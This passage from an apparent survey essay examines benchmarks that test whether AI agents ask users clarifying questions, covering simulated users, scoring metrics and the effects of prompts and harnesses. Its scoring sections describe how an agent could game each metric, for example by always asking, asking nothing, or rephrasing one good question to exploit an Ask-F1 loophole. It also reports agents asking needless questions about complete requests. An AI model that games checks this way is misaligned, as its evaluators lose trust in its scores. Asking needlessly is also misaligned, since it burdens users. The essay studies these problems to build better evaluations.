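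Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. They could see the notes and an automatic check of each plan, so they didn't have to work out whether the plan was feasible. Tang and colleagues compared the participants' replies with those of a language model that had the same notes and basic rules.

People's replies averaged 24 characters, excluding spaces and punctuation, compared with 35 for the model. More importantly, when the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. The model left out that fact in only 7% of its replies. An agent working with people will therefore have to ask what is wrong more often.

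This had little visible effect on the final plans, however. After revisions, 7.6% of the plans (six sessions) were still impossible to carry out when people played the operator, compared with 6.1% (four sessions) when the model did. These are too few sessions to show a real difference. The agent's initial plans were impossible to carry out more often with the simulated operator (48.5%) than with people (32.9%).

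The study can't show how people would respond to a broad question such as "Any other constraints?", the kind on which the disclosure rules differ most. Ask2Decide's operators are supposed to answer only questions about a specific object, such as a particular vehicle, and Tang and colleagues asked the human participants to follow the same rule.

Agents could do better or worse with real people than with UserBench's simulated traveller, so UserBench scores aren't necessarily too high, even though τ-bench scores usually are. The traveller is more cooperative than many people because it stays polite and never gives up, but its reply rules also keep it from saying things that a real traveller might say plainly.

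In all three studies, the participants were playing a role. They read their goal from a screen, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, and they had little to lose if the agent got it wrong. Real users may be less certain of their goals and more persistent when something matters to them.

### Are the requests themselves realistic?

Zhang and colleagues checked the faults in Drift-Bench++ against 16,596 multi-turn sessions collected over ten weeks from a commercial agent platform. They compared what users asked for with the platform's record of their intent. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch. The mismatches covered all four of the benchmark's fault families.

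This is good evidence that such faults occur in practice, but the rate across all sessions may not be 23.7%. The judges may have agreed more easily on some kinds of request than on others, and the analysis excluded single-turn conversations. Sessions with a mismatch also needed more tool calls and received lower ratings on average. The mismatch may have caused this, but people may also be more likely to leave things out when a task is complicated.

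The figure is lower than in the VagueBench study, where over half of the real queries lacked critical information. The two studies covered different products and used different definitions. A query can lack necessary information without misrepresenting what the user wants, and vice versa.

VagueBench's test requests are also less natural than their source suggests. Zhang and colleagues started with over 100,000 real queries and kept only the 4,930 that were complete enough to rewrite. They then removed wording that shows what the user wants done, such as the verb "summarize", and wording that shows how to do it, such as the number of bullet points.

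In one example, a user wants a summary of an article in five bullet points that focus on its economic implications. The partly vague version of this request is "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". Few people would specify the number of bullet points but not say what they wanted done, and the bullet points make a summary the obvious guess. The fully vague version, "Help me work on this article", sounds much more like something a person might type.

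The hidden goals in VagueBench come from real people, but the gaps in the requests don't, because the original writers had given plenty of detail. People who write vague requests may want different things from people who write detailed ones, or may not have decided on the details yet. Researchers could use queries that were vague to begin with, but they would have to guess the hidden goals or ask the people who wrote the queries.

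A request can also be clear and complete but ask for the wrong thing. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes someone who asks how to thicken frosting because it keeps sliding off their cupcakes, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. This is called an XY problem, in which the user wants to achieve X, assumes that Y will do it, and asks only about Y. The benchmark, from the research institute Ai2, has more than 8,000 such questions.

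A summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *XYBench* (2026), reports results for questions programmers asked on Stack Overflow. Five models included a solution to the real problem in 59% to 71% of their answers but focused on it in only 35% to 41%, compared with 55% of the highest-rated human answers. When choosing between two answers, the models picked the one that focused on the real goal 71% to 84% of the time.

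The models therefore seem better at recognising a useful answer than at writing one. Adding a line asking them to correct misunderstandings helped them identify more of these, but barely changed what their answers focused on. The human figure of 55% shows that even a popular answer often deals mainly with the question as asked.

UserBench can't test for this problem, because its traveller leaves things out but never asks for something that would defeat their own purpose. The premise faults in Drift-Bench++ are closer to it, but even there, asking about a missing detail won't necessarily help. An agent could ask the baker how thick the frosting should be, what kind it is and how many cupcakes there are, and still not learn that the cupcakes are warm.

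### The case for simulators

The main advantage of simulated users is that they save people's time. UserBench's results for 11 models in two settings required 10,362 conversations. Participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues took about nine or ten minutes per task. At that rate, people would have to spend roughly 1,600 hours playing the traveller, and more for each new model.

Simulators also make comparisons fairer in some ways. They can start each conversation afresh, while a person who has already talked to one agent may anticipate the next one's questions. Researchers can rerun the same task with one setting changed, such as the user's patience. Because the simulator starts with a hidden goal, researchers can also check whether the agent found it. In the commercial sessions that Zhang and colleagues analysed, judges had to rely on the platform's record of what people wanted.

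Some of the problems with realism can be reduced. Tang and colleagues used their human sessions to build a second simulated operator, called CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program decides how the operator will behave, using the rates at which people accepted plans, rejected them, gave hints or stated a correction. It also sets the length of the reply and the maximum number of facts.
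2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about.
3. The model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

This resembles the division of labour in Drift-Bench++, except that the rates come from people instead of the designers. Across 11 measures, CalOp's average distance from human replies was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the ordinary simulator. After a wrong plan, CalOp withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate of 43%. CalOp was slightly less accurate, however. In the same check, 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented, while the ordinary simulator made no such errors.

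Prompting a model to behave more like a person may be less dependable than having a program control how often the simulated user does something. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some features became more human, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They regard this as a small initial experiment.

CalOp's rates come from only 19 people answering one agent about planning tasks, so they may not apply to travellers choosing hotels. A travel benchmark would need its own human conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of conversations and evaluating it with another, since it could otherwise match only the people it copied.

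They also suggest a compromise between the two methods. Researchers can test many agents with a simulator, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. For UserBench, people could play the traveller in a few dozen scenarios and answer broad questions however they liked. That would show whether agents need to ask about one preference at a time with people too, or only because of UserBench's rules.

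## How questions are scored

The simplest way to score an agent is to check the result. If the shopper from the earlier example gets suitable black jeans for under $20, the agent passes. But an agent that never asked about the budget would also pass if it happened to pick a cheap enough pair, which in that task would happen more than half the time. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (April 2026), criticizes tests of coding agents for the same reason, since an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks a good question.

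The lucky agent served this shopper well without bothering them with questions, but its success is a poor guide to how it will do with the next shopper, whose budget may rule out more of the options. An agent can also ask the right question and then fail because it can't do the task. Researchers therefore score the questions as well as the result.

### Precision, recall and cost

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that ask about something hidden. Recall is the share of the hidden requirements that the agent recovers. Researchers usually measure the burden on the user by counting questions or deducting points from a budget. UserBench's rate of valid messages is a form of precision, and its active elicitation rate is a form of recall.

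Suppose a traveller has four hidden preferences: a direct flight, business class, a hotel breakfast and a hotel rating of at least 8. Agent A asks whether a connection would be all right and then books. Agent B asks ten questions. Four uncover the preferences, and the other six are about things that don't matter to this traveller, such as luggage and airlines.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
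| Questions | 1 | 10 |
| Preferences found | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Precision | 100% | 40% |
| Recall | 25% | 100% |
| F1 | 40% | 57% |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Agent B scores higher here, which seems right for an expensive flight that the traveller can't cancel. For a restaurant suggestion, most people would rather have Agent A, but Agent B would still score higher.

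A limit on questions can change the comparison. Drift-Bench++ gives the user a patience budget of 10 points, and a question normally uses 2, so Agent B would have to stop after five questions under that limit. If two of those were useful, its recall would be 50% and its F1 44%, barely better than Agent A's.

On its own, each measure is easy to game:

| Measure | How an agent can do well without understanding the user |
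|---|---|
| Task success | Guess, or keep trying if the test allows several answers |
| Precision | Ask one safe question and stop |
| Recall | Ask about everything |
| Cost | Ask nothing |
| Accuracy in deciding whether to ask | Always ask, if most of the requests are vague |

### Requests that need no questions

The last row of the table shows why benchmarks include clear tasks as controls. Without them, an agent could score well by always asking. Even on IN3, the benchmark by Qian and colleagues with 95 vague tasks and 13 clear ones, always asking would be right 88% of the time.

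A fairer score would average the agent's accuracy on the vague tasks and on the clear ones. An agent that always asks would then score (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, as would one that never asks. But 13 clear tasks are too few to measure the rate of needless questions precisely. If an agent asked needlessly on two of them, its measured rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

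Later tests have a better balance of requests that do and don't call for a question. An agent that always asked would be right half the time in the household tasks based on ALFWorld, and 45% of the time in AmbiBench, which tests agents that operate phone apps.

Tang and colleagues ran a control of this kind for Ask2Decide, their test of planning agents. When the operator held back the day's changes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked more than 100 questions over 24 tasks. When the operator's first message included all the changes, it asked only one or two. This suggests that the model doesn't ask out of habit. However, the researchers told it to ask before planning in the first case but not in the second, which probably explains part of the difference.

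### Earned and inferred success

In Drift-Bench++, Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's success according to whether it knew everything the user wanted. If S is the reward for the final answer, H is the set of hidden requirements and E is the set that the agent recovered, then

Earned = average of S × [H ⊆ E]

Inferred = average of S × [H ⊄ E]

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A success therefore counts as "earned" only if the agent recovered every hidden requirement before its final answer, and as "inferred" otherwise. Both averages exclude conversations with no hidden requirements.

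The table shows results for WebShop, the simulated online shop, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. Just Ask lets the model ask questions in its own way. Belief Graph tracks which parts of the request are uncertain, BED-LLM picks the question expected to yield the most information, and CTA weighs the benefit of a question against the downside of asking it. Success, earned and inferred are rewards out of 100, with partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the conditions.

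| Method | Success | Earned | Inferred | Aim | Recovery | Patience left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 52.5 | – | – | – | – | 4.49 |
| Just Ask | 54.8 | 19.2 | 31.4 | 35.7% | 33.9% | 2.35 |
| Belief Graph | 45.6 | 5.3 | 35.5 | 29.2% | 14.2% | 2.89 |
| BED-LLM | 56.0 | 26.6 | 26.0 | 34.9% | 48.5% | 1.85 |
| CTA | 53.2 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 31.3% | 48.1% | 1.50 |

With Just Ask, about 62% of the reward in conversations with hidden requirements came from those in which the agent never learned everything. (The earned and inferred figures add up to 50.6 instead of 54.8 because the success figure also covers conversations with nothing to recover.)

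An agent gets only inferred credit if it finds out three of four requirements and guesses the last, or if it works out the answer from context, so inferred success isn't always luck. Zhang and colleagues consider inference a valid skill and don't penalise it. A rejected proposal uses up 4 patience points, so an agent that asks nothing can have two proposals rejected and still submit a third.

Earned success may also include conversations in which the questions made no difference. Just Ask recovered everything in 33.9% of conversations, and its average reward was 19.2 / 33.9 = 0.57 in those and 31.4 / 66.1 = 0.47 in the rest. The agent did only slightly better when it knew everything, and even that gap may reflect a difference in task difficulty between the two groups.

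An agent can therefore increase its earned success by asking about things it would have guessed correctly. This may partly explain BED-LLM's results. Its earned success was 7.4 points higher than Just Ask's and its inferred success was 5.4 points lower, but its overall success was only 1.2 points higher.

An agent can "earn" success without asking anything, because Zhang and colleagues also give credit for requirements that it discovers with its tools. Earned success therefore shows that the agent had the information, but not that the user provided it. In the retail customer service tasks, the agent that wasn't allowed to ask had an earned score of 27.6, compared with 31.3 for Just Ask.

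The table's "aim" column is a version of precision. A question counts if it targets a requirement that the agent hasn't yet recovered, even if the user refuses to answer. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of questions that count in each conversation and then average the shares, leaving out conversations with no questions. This can inflate the score of an agent that asks few questions. If an agent asks one question that counts in one conversation, and ten questions of which one counts in another, its aim is 55%, although only 2 of its 11 questions counted.

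"Recovery" is the share of conversations in which the agent found every hidden requirement, so it is stricter than ordinary recall. Finding three out of four counts the same as finding none. This suits tasks where one missing detail ruins the result, but it hides gradual improvement.

Agents get a higher patience score when they interact less with the user. The agent that couldn't ask questions scored highest, but only 4.49, because users rejected some of its proposals.

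Users in Drift-Bench++ can change their minds, so Zhang and colleagues also measure how agents cope with a new goal. "Staleness" is the share of certain failures in which the final answer would have satisfied the user's previous goal. It was 8.4% for Just Ask and 9.7% for the agent that couldn't ask questions. "Reaction" is the number of turns from the last important change to an accepted answer, counted only in successful conversations. The agent that couldn't ask appeared to react fastest, in 4.2 turns compared with 8.6 for Just Ask, partly because it used no turns on questions. However, it also succeeded less often after a change.

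### Which facts are worth asking about

Precision and recall normally weight every hidden requirement equally, so a question about breakfast counts as much as one about the travel date. Tang and colleagues avoid this in Ask2Decide by calculating how much each fact matters. The benchmark's 43 tasks are all optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest routes for a fleet of vehicles, and a solver program can find the best plan for each.

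The method starts with a loss for each plan. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is how far it falls short of the best possible plan, as a fraction and up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing a fact h is then

Δ = minₓ max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}

Here, x is a plan. The formula gives the plan with the best worst-case result, which is the safest choice for an agent that doesn't know whether h is true. If Δ is zero, the same plan is best whether or not h is true, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

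In an invented example, the best route is 100 km, or 120 km if a van has to be back early. The 100 km route is impossible if the van has to be back early, so its worst loss is 1. The 120 km route always works but is 20% too long if there is no deadline, so its worst loss is 0.2. The 120 km route is therefore the safest plan, and Δ is 0.2.

A fact can reduce profit without being worth asking about. In a task about blending ingredients for sweets, a rise in the price of glucose syrup lowers the day's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best recipe is the same at either price, so asking about the price wouldn't recover any of the lost $450.

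Tang and colleagues use this calculation to create decoys called twins, which are facts that take the same form as the important ones but don't change the best plan. In a task with two vehicles, the records say that vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but this doesn't affect the plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, while one that thinks about its routes should ask about vehicle 1 more often.

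The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. Δ for vehicle 1's deadline is 0.353 for an agent with only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a hidden rule that no ride may exceed 25 minutes, Δ instead rises from zero to 0.141. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if it matters in either situation, so an agent can get credit for a question that has little value by the time it asks.

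The main score is the loss of the agent's first plan rather than a later one, because a rejection reveals that something is wrong even if the agent hasn't asked. The table also shows each model's results when it received all the facts at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Decoys learned | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
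| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Testing the models with all the facts provides a kind of control that UserBench lacks. It shows that the models could usually solve the problems and that missing information caused most of the drop in performance. When facts were missing, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts.

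The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the decoys, so they showed only a weak preference for relevant facts. The operator sometimes volunteered facts, but the gap was similar when counting only facts the models had specifically asked about. The preference disappeared in the 17 largest tasks that the solver could fully solve. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these tasks and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the decoys.

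These results may be slightly unfair to the models, because whether a fact is a decoy depends on its true value, which the agent can't know without asking. Vehicle 2's deadline doesn't matter at 10:40, but it might have mattered at 9:30. For most facts, the calculation compares only the old value with the true one, so a careful agent could have good reason to ask about some decoys, and even an ideal agent might not avoid them all.

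The difference between the two percentages also means little for an agent that rarely asks. GLM-5.3 Flash learned no decoys, but only because it learned almost nothing. Feedback over up to two revisions then reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three models ended with losses between 0.42 and 0.45, even though their first plans had differed much more. An agent that relied on rejections instead of questions could therefore do fairly well on its final plan.

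Scoring the first plan prevents this, but an agent might still improve that score by planning cautiously. For example, it could meet a deadline it had never asked about by bringing every vehicle back early, though the route would be longer.

### What the agent could have looked up

Some questions about what the user wants are unnecessary because the agent already has the answer. *iPrefBench* tests for this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events in a fictional user's life and can also ask a simulated user questions.

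For each missing detail, the designers decided whether the agent should infer it from the log or ask the user. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant they mean. The time and the number of people are ask-only details because they depend on the occasion. About 42% of the tasks have no ask-only details, so they serve as clear controls, although their requests are still incomplete.

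The questions are scored as follows, where A is the set of ask-only details in a task, E is the set that the agent elicited, and Q is every request for information that it made:

Recall = Σ|E| / Σ|A|

Precision = Σ|E| / Σ|Q|

Asking the same thing twice or asking about the usual restaurant lowers precision. Each request in a message counts separately, so an agent can't improve its precision by combining several in one message.

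| Model | Tasks fully correct | Ask-only details correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |

Even Claude Opus 5 elicited only about 44% of the details it could not have known without asking. It was much better at operating the phone, completing 91.6% of the required actions. In some failures, the model never considered the missing detail. For example, when a user asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged. In other failures, the agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often considered checking with the user, then decided against it.

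The high precision figures come from very few questions. The percentages are consistent with a total of 113 ask-only details. If that total is right, Gemini 3.7 Flash elicited 12 of them with 17 requests, and Claude Opus 5 elicited 50 with 76. Two or three more bad questions would noticeably lower Gemini's precision.

Agents also seem to guess some ask-only details correctly, even though the designers chose values that differed from the app's defaults where possible. Kimi K3 elicited only 15.9% of these details but got 39.3% right. The two figures use different kinds of average, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

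In a further experiment, the designers made Claude Sonnet 5 look for gaps and ask about them before starting each task. Recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%, and the share of fully correct tasks rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. Precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, so scoring by precision alone would have made the change look like a setback.

Precision can also rise for reasons that have little to do with better judgement. When models were given more of the user's history, they asked fewer questions that the history already answered, as the designers intended. But Qwen3.8-27B's recall of details it could learn only by asking also fell, from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full history.

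In *iPrefBench*, asking a question lowers an agent's precision if the log contains the answer. This is reasonable for a restaurant booking, where the question would probably be a nuisance, but many people would welcome a quick check that the agent has understood their habits correctly before it makes an expensive purchase.

### Making guesses fail

Elfeki and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI try to rule out lucky guesses with HiL-Bench, which has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are gaps or contradictions that the agent can't resolve alone. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick they must be. The agent can find some blockers only by looking through the code or the database.

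Each missing value must be something practically impossible to guess, such as an exact colour code. A common setting such as three retries isn't allowed, because an experienced programmer would probably guess it. The researchers also kept a task only if reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without help and at least one model usually passed it when given all the answers.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which gives the answer if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve at most one blocker. The scoring rule, Ask-F1, is the F1 formula with these definitions:

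Precision = relevant questions / all questions

Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Elfeki and colleagues chose F1 to discourage agents from asking too much. If an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers, it has 8% precision and 80% recall, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

These were the results for three of the models in the April paper. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

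| Tasks | Model | Passed with all answers given | Passed when able to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
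| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |

All three did far worse when they had to find the gaps themselves. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, while Gemini asked 6.6 per database task, and about two thirds of those were irrelevant.

A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean a higher task success rate. In the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the three but passed the most tasks. One reason is that F1 weights precision and recall equally, while a HiL-Bench task requires an answer to every blocker. On a task with four blockers, an agent that resolves two with two questions and an agent that resolves all four with eight questions both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the second has the information it needs to pass.

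Ask-F1 also has a loophole, because its definition of precision doesn't penalise repetition. Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent asks ten questions, two of which resolve one blocker each. Its precision is 20% and its Ask-F1 is 29%. If it then rephrases one of the good questions ten times, 12 of its 20 questions are relevant, and its Ask-F1 rises to 55% although it has learned nothing new. *iPrefBench*'s formula would cut the agent's precision to 10%. Elfeki and colleagues do penalise repeats in the reward they use for training, so the loophole would be easy to close.

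Like the strict simulated users described earlier, the colleague in HiL-Bench rejects broad questions, so precision partly measures how well an agent's questions fit the rules. Every task has at least three blockers, so Ask-F1 can't show whether an agent would avoid asking questions when nothing was missing.

Newer models pass far more of the tasks. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. The scores are unlabelled, but those for several older models closely match their pass rates in the April paper. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, with 38.3 compared with 24% across both kinds of task in April, so the test or its set-up may have changed. Even measured against 38.3, the best score has doubled.

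An agent is very unlikely to pass these tasks without resolving the blockers, so the best models must now be finding most of them. But the ranking gives only one figure for each model and doesn't show how many questions the models needed to ask.

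## How the agent's instructions, tools and timing change whether it asks

In the LHAW tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 87% of its attempts at rewritten office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a May 2026 study from PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested the same three models on office tasks taken from LHAW and reports lower rates of 52%, 23% and 0%, respectively.

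The models rank in the same order in both sets of figures, but Claude appears to ask usually in the first and rarely in the second. The later study used only seven of the 13 original tasks, and its prompt may also have differed, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Even within LHAW, Claude's asking rate ranged from 79% on office work to 11% on software repair. An asking rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and some parts of that set-up have a large effect on it.

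### Whether the agent can ask

An agent needs some way to reach the user before it can ask a question. Elfeki and colleagues point out that products provide this differently. Anthropic's Claude Code gives the model a dedicated tool for asking questions, while OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor have interactive modes. In a non-interactive mode, an agent can do little more than write its question and stop.

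Some tests set aside time for questions. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of freelance-style software jobs, the agent first inspects the client's files and asks questions, without writing the software. This is a reasonable way to test which questions an agent asks and when it stops asking, but it can't show whether the agent would have interrupted its own programming to ask.

### Permitting questions and urging them

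In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how the prompt affects whether agents ask questions. They had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, which removed most of the detail. Each agent received either the full or the shortened version, along with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction said the agent could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to check that it had all the information it needed before proceeding, and the strong one said asking was critical to success.

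In each cell below, the first figure is how often the agent asked about shortened problems and the second is how often it asked needlessly about full ones.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
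| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

These models are old, but their results suggest that testing with a single prompt can be misleading. DeepSeek-V2 asked about far more of the shortened problems than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did with the neutral wording, but fewer with the moderate wording. Llama asked more when urged to, but it asked about full and shortened problems alike, so it was no better at noticing gaps. With the strong wording, only Claude Sonnet 4 improved in both how much it asked and how well it noticed gaps.

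Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question when it had the choice. In a separate experiment where asking was compulsory, it asked about six questions per problem, more than any other model, and its questions brought out the most information. A model that never asks by choice may therefore still be able to ask useful questions.

A single sentence about the user can also change how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues added different notes to the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it 300 times with each note on MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark. Claude asked 186 questions with no note, 266 when the note described a user sitting in on the session and waiting to help, and 124 when the note described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The 80 extra questions for the waiting user raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points, while the 62 fewer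 for the executive lowered it by 6.6. Claude seems to have dropped some questions that mattered, despite the instruction to keep asking those.

Even results that sound spontaneous may depend on such instructions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* calls its 300 sessions "unscripted", but the prompt warned the agents that the task might lack critical information and told them to use the question tool to get it. Gemini 3 Flash still asked nothing in 100 sessions. The other two models' asking rates, 52% and 23%, would probably be lower without the warning.

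### The same model in different software

A harness is the software that runs a model. It assembles the text the model reads, gives the model tools and returns their results. Most benchmarks use one harness for every model, so they can't show how much the harness matters.

Huang and colleagues designed AM-Bench, published in October 2026, to find out. They adapted 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and 20 from Harness-Bench, which compares harnesses. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, and each pairing attempted every version of every task three times. The table shows how often each pairing asked the user for information or permission, averaged over the six kinds of incomplete request.

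| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked more than any other model in the NullClaw harness and less than any other in the OpenClaw harness. Unlike most models, GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw, at nearly twice its NullClaw rate. A ranking of these models by how readily they ask would therefore depend on the harness.

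Huang and colleagues found that asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models, but this is almost entirely due to NullClaw. The other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%, and without NullClaw the models differ more than the harnesses do. Individual pairings still vary. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked over four times as often in NanoBot as in OpenClaw.

It isn't clear why agents ask more in NullClaw, because its settings differed from the others in several ways at once, including disabled memory and a limited set of permitted commands. Agents in NullClaw asked more often by 17 percentage points when the request was incomplete and by about 6 points when it was complete. So part of the effect is a general tendency to ask, and the rest is specific to incomplete requests.

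Which harness performed best depended on whether the agents' questions were answered. In the actual runs, where nobody answered, agents in Codex succeeded on 22.2% of incomplete requests and those in NullClaw on 19.9%. The researchers estimated that with full answers, NullClaw would have reached 36.0% and Codex 29.6%. That estimate can overstate the success of agents that ask, because it ignores any rules they broke before asking.

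Whether the agent asked also depended on what the request left out. AM-Bench counts a success only if the agent finishes the task and obeys every constraint in the original request, including any missing from the rewritten version.

| Request | Asked | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
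| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents succeeded on 76.5% of complete requests. They asked questions most often when the request left out the goal, which is when it is hardest to continue without asking. When the request left out a constraint, they could continue easily and finished as often as they did with complete requests, but every finished task broke a rule.

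The 0% is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because an agent may have had no reason to ask. In one scheduling task, the complete request bans the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets. The rewrite drops the ban and suggests using "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this suggestion breaks a rule it had no way of suspecting.

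Developers can also add software that improves an agent's questions without retraining the model. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions by checking which unresolved choices would change how a program behaves. It raised the F1 score for questions from all four coding agents tested.

### Missing details, approval and impossible tasks

An agent may have reasons to contact the user besides a missing detail. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons for contacting the user, in 516 tasks that use nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Spotify. If a user wants to exchange a shirt for a larger one, the agent may find several recent shirt orders and have to ask which one the user means. It may find the larger size out of stock and have to report that the exchange is impossible. Or the price may have risen, and the user may want to approve the purchase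 first.

Chen and colleagues ran most of their models in two harnesses. In one, the agent writes short programs that operate the apps, and in the other it calls the apps' functions directly. The table shows the share of necessary questions that GPT-5.5 asked in each.

| Reason to contact the user | Published example | Writes programs | Calls functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing | The user wants to send a workout note but has two. | 51.0% | 37.3% |
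| The task is impossible as stated | The email address doesn't exist. | 80.4% | 53.9% |
| The user wants to approve something | A brother's payment doesn't match the price of his shopping list. | 75.1% | 74.1% |

The harness greatly affected whether GPT-5.5 reported impossible tasks but barely affected whether it sought approval. The examples suggest that this is because the approval tasks only require the agent to follow an instruction. The user typically states the condition in the request, for instance by saying that a brother forgets things and that the agent should check if the amounts don't match. To report that a task is impossible, the agent has to get far enough to run into the problem, and agents that write programs may get further.

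An impossible task is also easier to notice than a missing detail, because the app often returns an error. It returns no error when an agent attaches the first of two workout notes without asking which one the user meant. All six models asked the smallest share of the necessary questions in this category when they worked by writing programs.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, which rose to 78.1% when it received all the hidden information at the start and fell to 12.8% when the user refused to answer. Missing information therefore explains much of the difficulty, though slightly less than these figures suggest, because the conditions had different rules for success. When the user would answer, an agent had to ask every expected question, so a correct guess counted as a failure. In the other two conditions, it only had to complete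 the task.

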